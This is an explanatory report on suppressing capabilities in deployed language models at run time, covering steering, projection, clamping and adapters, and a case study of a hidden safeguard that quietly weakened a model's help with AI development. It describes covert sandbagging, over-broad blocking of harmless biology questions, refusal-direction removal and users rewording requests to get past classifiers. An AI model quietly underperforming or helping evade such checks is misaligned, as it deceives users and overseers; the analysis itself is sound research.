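# Suppressing capabilities in deployed AI models at run time: reliability and collateral damage

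## What it means to suppress a capability at run time

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and it uses the same weights for every request. This is a problem when a subject has both good and bad uses. Virology, for example, helps people develop vaccines, but parts of it would also help someone build a pathogen. A developer may therefore want to weaken one narrow ability and keep the rest. Runtime suppression attempts this while the model runs, using an intervention that the developer can switch off and that leaves the weights unchanged.

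Run-time suppression has reached commercial products. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a safeguard of this kind for its model Claude Fable 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Within days, it replaced the safeguard with one that hands flagged requests to another model (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). The research behind run-time suppression mostly uses much smaller open models.

### How a transformer computes

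Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to pick the next token.

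Much of the arithmetic inside a block has one simple form, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use as their starting point:

h_out = W h_in + b

Here h_in is the input vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Anyone who runs the model can edit h between layers, or change W or b for the duration of a request. They can also leave the network unchanged and rewrite the prompt or screen the finished answer. In this report, runtime suppression means a change inside the network.

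### Editing activations

The simplest edit adds a vector:

h → h + αv

The steering vector v is a direction in the same space as h, and the steering strength α sets how far the activation moves along v. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction. The developer chooses which layers and token positions to steer.

The vector usually comes from a difference of means. Researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in some property, run the model on both, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each set and subtract. For refusal, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives the formula as

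r = (1/|R|) Σ h(x) over x in R − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over x in N

where R holds the prompts that the model refused and N those that it did not. Averaging cancels what the two sets share, such as the chat format, and leaves what separates them. The recipe is cheap: Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 32 prompts on each side. It is also indiscriminate, because it picks up every systematic difference between the sets, including ones that nobody intended. Joad and colleagues built eleven refusal directions from eleven sets of prompts, and the typical cosine similarity between two of them was only 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

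Refusal is a behaviour, so applying the same method to a capability would require a different contrast, such as text on hazardous biology against other text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) proposed this comparison for future work. The resulting vector indicates that a text is about hazardous biology. Only an experiment can show whether moving the model's activations along it also makes the model worse at hazardous biology.

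Steering strengths have no common unit, so a value means very little without the model, the layer and the scaling. Joad and colleagues scaled their directions to length one, then searched for the smallest strength, α, that produced at least 90% refusals on harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones under a limit. They still needed α = 100 on Gemma-2-9B-it, compared with 2.5 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

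Instead of adding a vector, a developer can project a direction out. With r̂ for the direction scaled to length one, the operation is

h → h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Steering adds a fixed vector, so it changes every activation it is applied to, whether or not the unwanted component is present. For example, if an activation has just two numbers, (3, 4), and the unwanted direction is the first axis, steering with α = −2 gives (1, 4) and projection gives (0, 4). If a harmless request has the activation (0, 4), projection leaves it unchanged, but steering moves it to (−2, 4).

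Projection gives no control over the degree of suppression, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. The edited vector also may not be meaningful to the model, because zero can be an abnormal value. If activations on ordinary text sit around 5 along some direction, forcing that value to 0 gives later layers an input they have rarely received. In that paper, which studies a behaviour rather than a capability, projecting out the refusal direction made the model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produce nonsense.

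Clamping works on finer units. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the model's activations. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, most of them at or near zero, and the decoder rebuilds h from the list. Each entry is a feature with its own direction d in activation space, and many features tend to be active on a recognisable topic. To suppress a topic, the developer selects features that fire often on hazardous text and rarely on harmless text. Whenever a selected feature has a value z above zero, clamping sets it to a fixed negative number, −c. If the rest of the activation stays as it was, the result is

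h → h − (z + c) d

and where z is zero, nothing happens. Clamping is thus steering with a condition attached, checked at every token. The negative value matters. Farrell and colleagues, who were after a capability (answering questions on hazardous biology), found that setting features merely to zero was ineffective. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, pursued the same capability and raised the trigger slightly above zero, because they found exact zeros to be rare.

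### Loading an adapter

An adapter leaves the activations alone and supplements a weight matrix:

W → W + αBA

B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Their inner dimension, called the rank, is small, which keeps the adapter small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds 32,768. Researchers call the technique LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Training changes only B and A, not the base weights. Afterwards the operator can load the adapter, scale it through α, or remove it.

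In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained rank-4 adapters of this kind on the attention blocks of small models. The target behaviours were resisting prompts designed to extract harmful answers and avoiding misaligned conduct such as leaking private information. Training fixes the adapter's scale, so α = 1 is a natural setting. Their difference-of-means refusal vector had no such setting, so they had to search for a value and found 0.3.

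Xu and colleagues compare steering vectors and adapters in one framework by what each adds to the activation. A steering vector adds αv, the same amount for every input, so it is equivalent to changing the bias b. An adapter adds αBAh, which depends on h. The matrix A computes a few features of h, and B converts them into the update. An adapter can therefore have almost no effect on unrelated text, where Ah is close to zero, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, so the adapter has to learn it in training. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested a hybrid that adds a vector scaled by a learned measurement of the activation, and adds nothing when that measurement is negative.

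### Capabilities and behaviours

A capability is something a model can do when it tries, as distinct from a behaviour, which is something it tends to do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that, roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They keep the word in quotation marks, and their account does not require the model to be an agent.

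Testing such a claim requires a set of tasks and a standard of success, and the choice of tasks limits the conclusion. In their example, someone wants to know whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan vases helps answer this only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Similarly, multiple-choice questions on virology test whether a model recognises facts, which is one ingredient of the capability that worries people, dangerous laboratory work.

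Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, and count content filters and hidden prompts as background conditions. A removable steering vector would also be a background condition, so the base model would keep a capability that the deployed system may lack while the vector is switched on. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a related distinction between absent capabilities, which require training, and latent ones, which prompting or steering can bring out. A capability suppressed at run time is latent in this sense.

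Most of the steering literature is about changing behaviour, and success at that is weak evidence that steering can suppress a capability. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is typical. Its steering targets are behaviours, including refusal, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it treats general capabilities only as something to protect. Steering a model towards refusal makes one answer more likely than another when the model could already produce both, whereas suppressing a capability has to stop the model from producing the right answer even when the prompt is designed to elicit it as strongly as possible.

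Test scores can also make it hard to tell a lost capability from a change in how a model answers. Farrell and colleagues examined a model trained with RMU, an unlearning method that retrains a few layers to distort activations on hazardous text. The model chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% for the original model, so part of the fall in its score may come from favoring that option.

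### Capability control as a goal of its own

Developers usually treat restricting dangerous capabilities as part of alignment, the effort to make a model act on human intentions and values. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for separating the two. They reason that alignment depends on context, since an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and that attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. In their view, capability control should set hard limits that hold in every context, even when people try to get around them. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits whatever the stated purpose.

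They sort the available controls into layers:

- The data layer determines what the model learns from, through filtering, careful selection or synthetic text.
- The learning layer changes weights or internal representations. It includes refusal training, unlearning, adapters and also steering, since finding a steering vector takes a dataset and some computation beforehand.
- The system layer surrounds the finished model with prompts, input and output filters, and monitors.

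Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to combine the layers because each fails in a different way. They argue that even a fully aligned model would need further control, because context-dependent judgement is exactly what attackers manipulate. They concede much of the objection that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove a piece without harming general reasoning, but maintain that making misuse harder is worthwhile even if removal is imperfect.

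The concession matters for runtime suppression, which can at best make a capability harder to elicit. Their definition is too loose for the argument, because it covers limits on "permissible model behaviors" while the examples are mostly capabilities. They conjecture that capability control, more than alignment proper, causes most of the performance loss that people attribute to safety training. As evidence, they point out that models refuse harmless requests, which fits the conjecture but doesn't measure the two contributions separately.

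### Suppression and removal

Suppressing a capability keeps the model from showing it but, unlike removal, leaves it in the model. Siddiqui and colleagues state that steering can only suppress, because it doesn't change the weights, and Farrell and colleagues accept the same limit for clamping. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains the weights can trivially delete the code that edits the activations. Editing activations therefore makes sense only where the developer keeps the weights private and users reach the model through an interface. An adapter that the operator loads separately has the same limit, even though Siddiqui and colleagues class adapters with training methods, some of which they think can remove a capability.

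Removal is harder to define. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a different paper under the same heading, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a strict standard. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the altered model and Θ_R is the retrained one. Because training involves chance, a procedure may yield different models, and L is the probability distribution over them. τ is the permitted gap. Under this standard, a few correct answers about the forgotten material need not count as failure, because the retrained model might also manage them from related knowledge, but a model that refuses every question on the subject would fail.

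Yoon and colleagues recognise that the standard fits hazardous capabilities poorly. A request to forget bomb-making does not specify a dataset, and someone has to make a policy choice about whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the surrounding chemistry. They therefore treat WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a measure of capability suppression.

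The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of unlearning: behavioural suppression, where the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts; weakening of the model's internal representations; and true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker with full access to the weights. Which of these has occurred in a model cannot be determined from its answers alone. Jang and Lee (2026) raise this objection to output-based tests of unlearning in *Suppression or Deletion*, and propose looking for surviving features inside the model and trying to restore them by steering.

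The table sets runtime suppression beside its alternatives.

| Method | What the developer does | What stays inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model on examples of declining | The knowledge, plus a habit of not sharing it |
| Blocking classifier | Has a separate program stop the request or the answer | Everything |
| Fallback | Sends a flagged request to a weaker model | Everything in the stronger model, which does not answer |
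| Unlearning | Retrains the weights against certain knowledge | Often traces that later training can revive |
| Data filtering | Leaves the topic out of the training data | Related facts, and whatever the filter missed |
| Runtime suppression | Edits activations or loads an adapter | Everything in the base weights |

Even data filtering cannot guarantee that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model may piece such knowledge together from harmless information, and this becomes more plausible as the model's general skill increases.

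### What the evidence has to answer

Any attempt at runtime suppression raises three questions: whether it reduces the target capability, whether it reduces anything else, and whether the reduction in the target capability lasts.

To measure how much knowledge a model has kept, Khoriaty and colleagues first subtract the 25% that guessing earns on a test with four options. By their measure, a model that drops from 60% to 30% has kept one seventh of the above-chance knowledge it had shown. Evaluators also need to check that the model still writes sensibly and attempts the questions, because gibberish and refusals lower a score just as ignorance does.

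Collateral damage is most likely in adjacent skills, such as general microbiology when the target is virology, and a history test cannot detect it. Some damage is likely at high strengths. Xu and colleagues increased the strength of vectors, adapters and direct weight changes, and found that with each method, models kept to the task best near zero strength and less well as the strength grew. They targeted behaviours and concepts in the text. The problem may be worse for capabilities, because the skill to be weakened and the skills to be kept can draw on the same knowledge.

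Whether a capability stays suppressed depends on what the person trying to restore it can do. Ding and colleagues fix the steering strength once and then vary the prompt, using role-play, translation and encoded text, which resembles what an ordinary user can do. Someone who can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples, has a stronger tool. In that case, the useful measurement is how much data and computation they need to restore the capability.

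## A deployed case in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic is the only developer known to have announced runtime suppression in a commercial model. The safeguard in Claude Fable 5 targeted the model's ability to help develop the most advanced language models. Anthropic replaced it after about two days because of public anger, and released almost no measurements of its effects. The episode still gives some evidence about side effects. It also shows why a developer might prefer hidden suppression to an open block, and what drawbacks an open block has.

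### The announcement and the reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first offered only to vetted partners that defend important software, but the two have different safeguards. Fable 5 runs with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over and the user sees a notice. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

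The system card that Anthropic published the same day described a further safeguard for requests aimed at frontier LLM development, such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up distributed training and designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as example methods. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes LoRA adapters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to the longer extract in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz), it also expected little change in the model's behaviour beyond the intended one.

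The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling it "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests that the classifier flagged would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity already did. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and on 11 June it replaced the description in the system card.

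### Reasoning failures in the prototypes

The revised card keeps one short passage on the withdrawn version, and it is the only published evidence of the safeguard's side effects. The passage appears in a chapter on model welfare, which concerns whether a model may have experiences or interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed instances of Mythos 5, and that these failures led to apparent distress. It compares the failures to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in an earlier model, in which the model keeps abandoning the answer it has just settled on.

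Anthropic then tracked apparent distress during development, using outward signs and probes that read the model's internal activations. The version it launched showed no more apparent distress than the model without the safeguard.

That result is better evidence about distress than about reasoning. The two tend to occur together. In its September card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that training responses with high uncertainty and repeated changes of answer were three to five times more likely to express distress. But a model can also reason badly without showing distress, for instance by settling on a poor design and calmly defending it. Anthropic gave no failure rates for the prototypes or the launched version, and did not say which tasks the prototypes failed on. The failures may have been confined to LLM development, where some loss of ability was intended, or may have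 spread to other work.

The company also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later fallback arrangement but still raised some concerns. The interviews are relevant to welfare but don't measure what the model could do.

### Missing measurements

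Anthropic has never said which method it ran, and a rewritten prompt alone would not count as runtime suppression in the sense used here. The revised card's phrase, "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", would cover all three methods. An internal edit that kept pushing the model away from conclusions it had reached could explain the thrashing in the prototypes, but so might a hidden instruction that contradicted the user's request.

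The size of the reduction is also unknown, because Anthropic published no direct comparison of Fable 5 on the same LLM-development tasks with the safeguard on and off. The card does include a fairly close benchmark, FrontierSWE, which consists of 17 very long engineering problems. Some involve machine-learning research, such as designing new training optimisers. But Anthropic reports a result for Fable 5 and none for Mythos 5, so the benchmark can't be used to measure the effect of any safeguard.

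Anthropic also did not publish results for adjacent skills, such as training small models for scientific work, debugging numerical code or running large computing clusters. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would weaken help with AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Goldman quotes him but gives no example of a degraded answer, so his complaint, like Anthropic's expectation of minimal impact, was a prediction about collateral damage.

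The 0.03% figure is how often the gate would open, so it limits how many requests the suppression could damage. In a hypothetical 100 million requests, that would be 30,000. Anthropic did not say how badly the model performed on those requests or how many of them had nothing to do with frontier LLMs.

Fable 5's scores on ordinary programming tests are not much better as evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it scored 95%, against 95.5% for Mythos 5. This suggests that the safeguards as a whole rarely interfered with everyday software work. But if the gate never turned suppression on during the test, the score does not measure how precise the suppression is when active. Anthropic also did not state which version of the LLM-development safeguard was running during these tests.

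### Why Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden

Anthropic introduced the restriction out of concern that Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It acknowledged being unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such a rule deters only people who respect it. Mowshowitz reports that the company later named foreign adversaries as the restriction's main target, and observes that contract terms and account bans have almost no effect on them.

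He also points out a tension with the card's risk assessment, in which Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The two positions are compatible if a model can speed up research well before it can do the research alone. The case for a restriction still depends on how large the speed-up is and how much of it a competitor could get from Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

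Anthropic's reasons for secrecy were more technical. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users' probing. Anthropic said a hidden one could have a narrower target and ship quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

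According to Mowshowitz, this happens because an evader learns from every visible block that a particular wording failed, and can keep rewording until a request gets through. The developer then has to block a wider range of requests, which catches more innocent users. He quotes one user who said Fable 5 would help with interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, if the request kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz suspects that such posts were mostly jokes, but a serious evader could use the same approach.

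Hiding the safeguard removes only part of this feedback. An evader can still run the code that Fable 5 writes, compare it with another model's, or describe the same task as something harmless and see whether the answer improves. But the evader lacks a reliable example of the model at full strength, and a slightly inefficient training pipeline is much harder to recognise automatically than a refusal. The advantage of hiding the safeguard therefore depends on the suppression being subtle, which may also leave a competitor with most of the help it wanted. Without a measurement of the target capability, nobody outside Anthropic can judge how much help the safeguard withheld in exchange for being hard to detect.

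The same reasoning seems to favour hidden suppression for cybersecurity and biology too, yet Anthropic used visible fallback for both from the start. This may be because partial suppression is acceptable for slowing a competitor but too weak for preventing a biological attack. If so, the choice suggests that Anthropic had limited confidence in suppression.

Mowshowitz accepts the technical argument but still thinks the decision was a serious mistake, because it ignored the harm that suspicion does. He argues that if people feared sabotage on 3% of queries, this would do more harm than a visible downgrade on 0.3% of them. His figures are only illustrative, but a later episode supports his general point. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July after an export ban, users insisted that it had become less intelligent. Outside testers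 needed a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. They could trace the drop because another model was giving the answers. If Fable 5 had given the weaker answers itself, it would have been much harder to distinguish suppression from ordinary variation in its performance.

### Errors that users cannot see

A visible safeguard lets users report its mistakes. When Anthropic announced the reversal, it asked users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said the reports help it tune the classifiers. Users who cannot see the intervention do not know to report it, and may blame their own prompt or use a bad answer.

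Anthropic answered this objection by saying that a narrower gate makes fewer errors. It could also have looked for errors itself, since customers must let it keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. But Anthropic would have had to recognise legitimate work in unfamiliar fields, and outsiders could not have checked the error rate it claimed. Outside checks are especially important because, when the targeted requests are rare, most of the requests flagged by even an accurate gate can be harmless.

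Safety researchers had particular reason to worry because much of their work is training, modifying and testing language models, and their requests can resemble a competitor's. Understanding AI notes the fear that the policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Hidden suppression is especially a problem for benchmarking because a researcher would record the lowered score as the model's real ability. Anthropic replied in the card that its classifiers had a narrow target and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. That may have been accurate, but researchers could not know whether their own projects were in that majority. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model for his own work on building models.

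After the reversal, researchers could see when Fable 5 handed over their request, but Anthropic warned them to expect more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the change on 11 June but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of restrictions.

Some of the criticism concerned competition and would apply equally to an open block. Lambert described the policy as partly an attempt to entrench Anthropic's market position. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its lead. Mowshowitz replied that a company may reasonably refuse to let its product help build rival products, and that customers could still use Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before.

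### The argument about inference integrity

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises the broader objection that a company's account of its training is little assurance if the company can change the model's behavior afterwards, at inference, when the model is producing answers. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Under one passage, Claude should help as well as it can or make its shortcomings clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly pushed Claude in the opposite direction.

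Forethought considers such changes easier to conceal than a change in training goals. A company can introduce and withdraw them quickly, and limit them to a few users, such as members of one political party, or to a single person. A classifier could trigger dishonesty on sensitive questions, or make an otherwise impartial model favour a particular government. Governments could also press companies to use these tools on their behalf, as they have pressed social media platforms to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

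Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of a card of more than 300 pages, but did not include it in the launch post's list of topics that trigger a fallback. Even someone who had read page 13 could not tell whether the safeguard had affected a given answer.

Mowshowitz offers a different defence, arguing that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, mostly through training, so critics should not treat hidden limits as new. This is partly fair, but a limit that comes from training normally affects everyone who uses the model, so outsiders have a chance to find it by testing, whereas one that depends on a gate may never appear in their tests.

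A model with a suppressed capability may still be trying as hard as it can. If Anthropic's intervention worked that way, then Anthropic, not Claude, was sandbagging and fell short of the constitution's standard. Lambert's description of such a model as "categorically misaligned" would then be imprecise, though the distinction doesn't help a customer who gets a bad answer. Forethought's proposed remedy is more direct. It wants companies to publish "system specs" that cover the whole deployed product, including anything that surrounds or alters the model.

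In the same system card, Anthropic lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm. Mowshowitz remarks on the tension between this concern and a safeguard that deliberately gave those developers worse help. An engineer who received the worse help would have difficulty telling whether Anthropic or the model had decided to give it.

Forethought takes the incident as proof that other hidden interventions are technically feasible. The incident does show that a company can connect a classifier to this kind of intervention and deploy it in a major product. It is weaker evidence that the intervention will work as intended, because Anthropic never reported how well its own worked. The risk of hidden interventions is most plausible for behaviours such as honesty or political bias, which are closer to what most steering research has tried to change.

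Besides system specs, Forethought asks companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that switch on under certain conditions, and to prominently announce the ones they disclose. It concedes that such pledges are fairly weak protection because they depend on employees to expose violations. It hopes that outside verification will eventually replace them.

### What fallback costs

In Anthropic's apps, the switch to an Opus model is automatic. Developers who use the standard API get a blocked request and a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. One advantage of fallback is that we can measure how much it reduces performance. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its safeguards running, so comparing its results with those of Mythos 5 gives a rough estimate of the safeguards' effect.

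| Test (score in %) | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

Only Terminal-Bench shows a clear loss. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 completed the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on this test, so if the interrupted trials had been typical, the switch to Opus 4.8 should have lowered Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points. Fable 5 actually scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. Chance may explain part of the difference. The safeguards may also have fired on tasks that Opus 4.8 finds unusually hard, or changing models partway through a task may itself have lowered the score. If the whole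 loss came from the interrupted trials, the average score on them fell by about 18 points.

The September results show a similar pattern on a newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with a standard error of up to 2 points on each score. According to paddo, an Anthropic footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks involve no cybersecurity. The gap is collateral damage from the gate. It does not measure the effect of the LLM-development safeguard, for which Anthropic has published no separate figure.

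The gate's collateral damage was most obvious in biology. Understanding AI found that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later explained that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a better classifier. By August it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

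The improvement points to a practical strength of fallback. Anthropic could see which harmless requests the gate was catching, hear from the people affected, and adjust the gate without changing the model. Hidden suppression was supposed to make such a broad gate unnecessary, but we can't tell how many false positives it would have avoided by comparing 0.03% of traffic with 5% of sessions, because the two figures count different things on different subjects.

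How much a fallback affects the user also depends on which model takes over. By August, Fable 5 was passing biology requests to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5 scored 42.0%. A fallback model can thus be weaker at the target capability but stronger at something else, in which case a mistaken switch may do the user little or no harm.

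Switching to a fallback model can change behaviour as well as capability. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated its automated alignment tests with the safeguards on, using about 720 simulated investigations per model. Switching made results slightly worse on several measures because the fallback model was less well aligned. Anthropic notes that the fallback model could also give less help to someone with harmful aims.

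### The safeguard after June

Anthropic kept the restriction on LLM development after making it visible. According to a footnote in the September card, during the alignment tests of Fable 5.1, blocks related to AI research and development or biology led to a fallback to Opus 5, and cybersecurity blocks led to a fallback to Opus 4.8.

It is less clear which restrictions apply to Fable 5.2, released in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the two models differ mainly in those areas. Both sources are describing how the models differ, so they would leave out a restriction that applied to both. Such a restriction is plausible because Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 in the September tests with every classifier except the cybersecurity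 ones.

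## Why suppressing one capability disturbs others

Anthropic never explained why its early prototypes caused reasoning failures, but side effects are likely from any edit to a model's activations because all the model's concepts share the same few thousand numbers. A change meant for one concept therefore also affects others. Researchers have derived a formula for this damage and methods for reducing it. Their experiments mostly concern refusal and other behaviours, so the results apply to capabilities only by analogy.

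### Overlapping directions

Steering usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents each meaningful concept as roughly one direction in activation space. If f is such a direction, scaled to length one, then f · h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h. Adding a steering vector changes this reading by

f · (h + αv) − f · h = α (f · v)

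If v also has length one, f · v is the cosine similarity between the two directions. The reading stays the same only if they are at right angles.

A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, and a model may need to represent many more concepts than that. According to the theory of superposition, the concepts' directions therefore overlap, but they seldom interfere because most concepts are absent from most texts. In a plane, for example, three concepts could lie 120 degrees apart, giving each pair a cosine similarity of −0.5. Steering along one of them with α = −2 then raises the readings of the other two by 1.

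Random directions overlap less in larger models because there are more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, positive or negative, and later layers can filter out small disturbances. But strong steering magnifies even small overlaps. At α = 100, the reading along an unrelated direction would typically shift by about 1.6. Skills closely related to the target are likely to overlap with it far more than random directions do.

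*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that unintended differences between the two sets of prompts can add to the overlap. If the hazardous biology texts are mostly laboratory protocols and the harmless texts are mostly news, the vector will partly represent protocols.

A more carefully chosen direction causes less collateral damage. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), projecting out a difference-of-means refusal direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Projecting out a direction trained with a penalty for side effects lowered the score only to 56.7.

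Researchers disagree about how much superposition there is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence, part of which came from an early image model called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons (individual units) in the model's last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, and reports that after ordinary improvements 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the residual stream, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

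Even if every neuron had a clear function, suppressing a capability would still have side effects. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. Switching this neuron off to weaken knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken an answer about the Bible. The damage would probably be slight, because many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an edit strong enough to remove the fact is likely to affect related facts as well.

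### A formula for the damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the expected squared change in the readings of non-target concepts. If an edit moves the activation from h to x, and δ = x − h, then

damage = E[(f · δ)²] = δᵀ Σ δ, with Σ = E[f fᵀ]

E stands for the average over all meaningful directions f other than the target. The second-moment matrix Σ measures how strongly those directions concentrate along each line through the space.

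Nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues replace the concept directions with the model's activations on ordinary text, which gives Σ = E[h hᵀ]. Disturbing a direction then carries a larger penalty when ordinary activations along it are large. They also considered building Σ from sparse autoencoder features, but this would require a good autoencoder for every edited layer, and simply adding up the features would ignore which ones tend to occur together.

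To find the least damaging activation for a given steering effect, Nguyen and colleagues fix the value of d · x, where d is the target direction and x is the activation, and keep the length of x constant. Their method searches the points that meet both conditions, which form something like a line of latitude on a globe.

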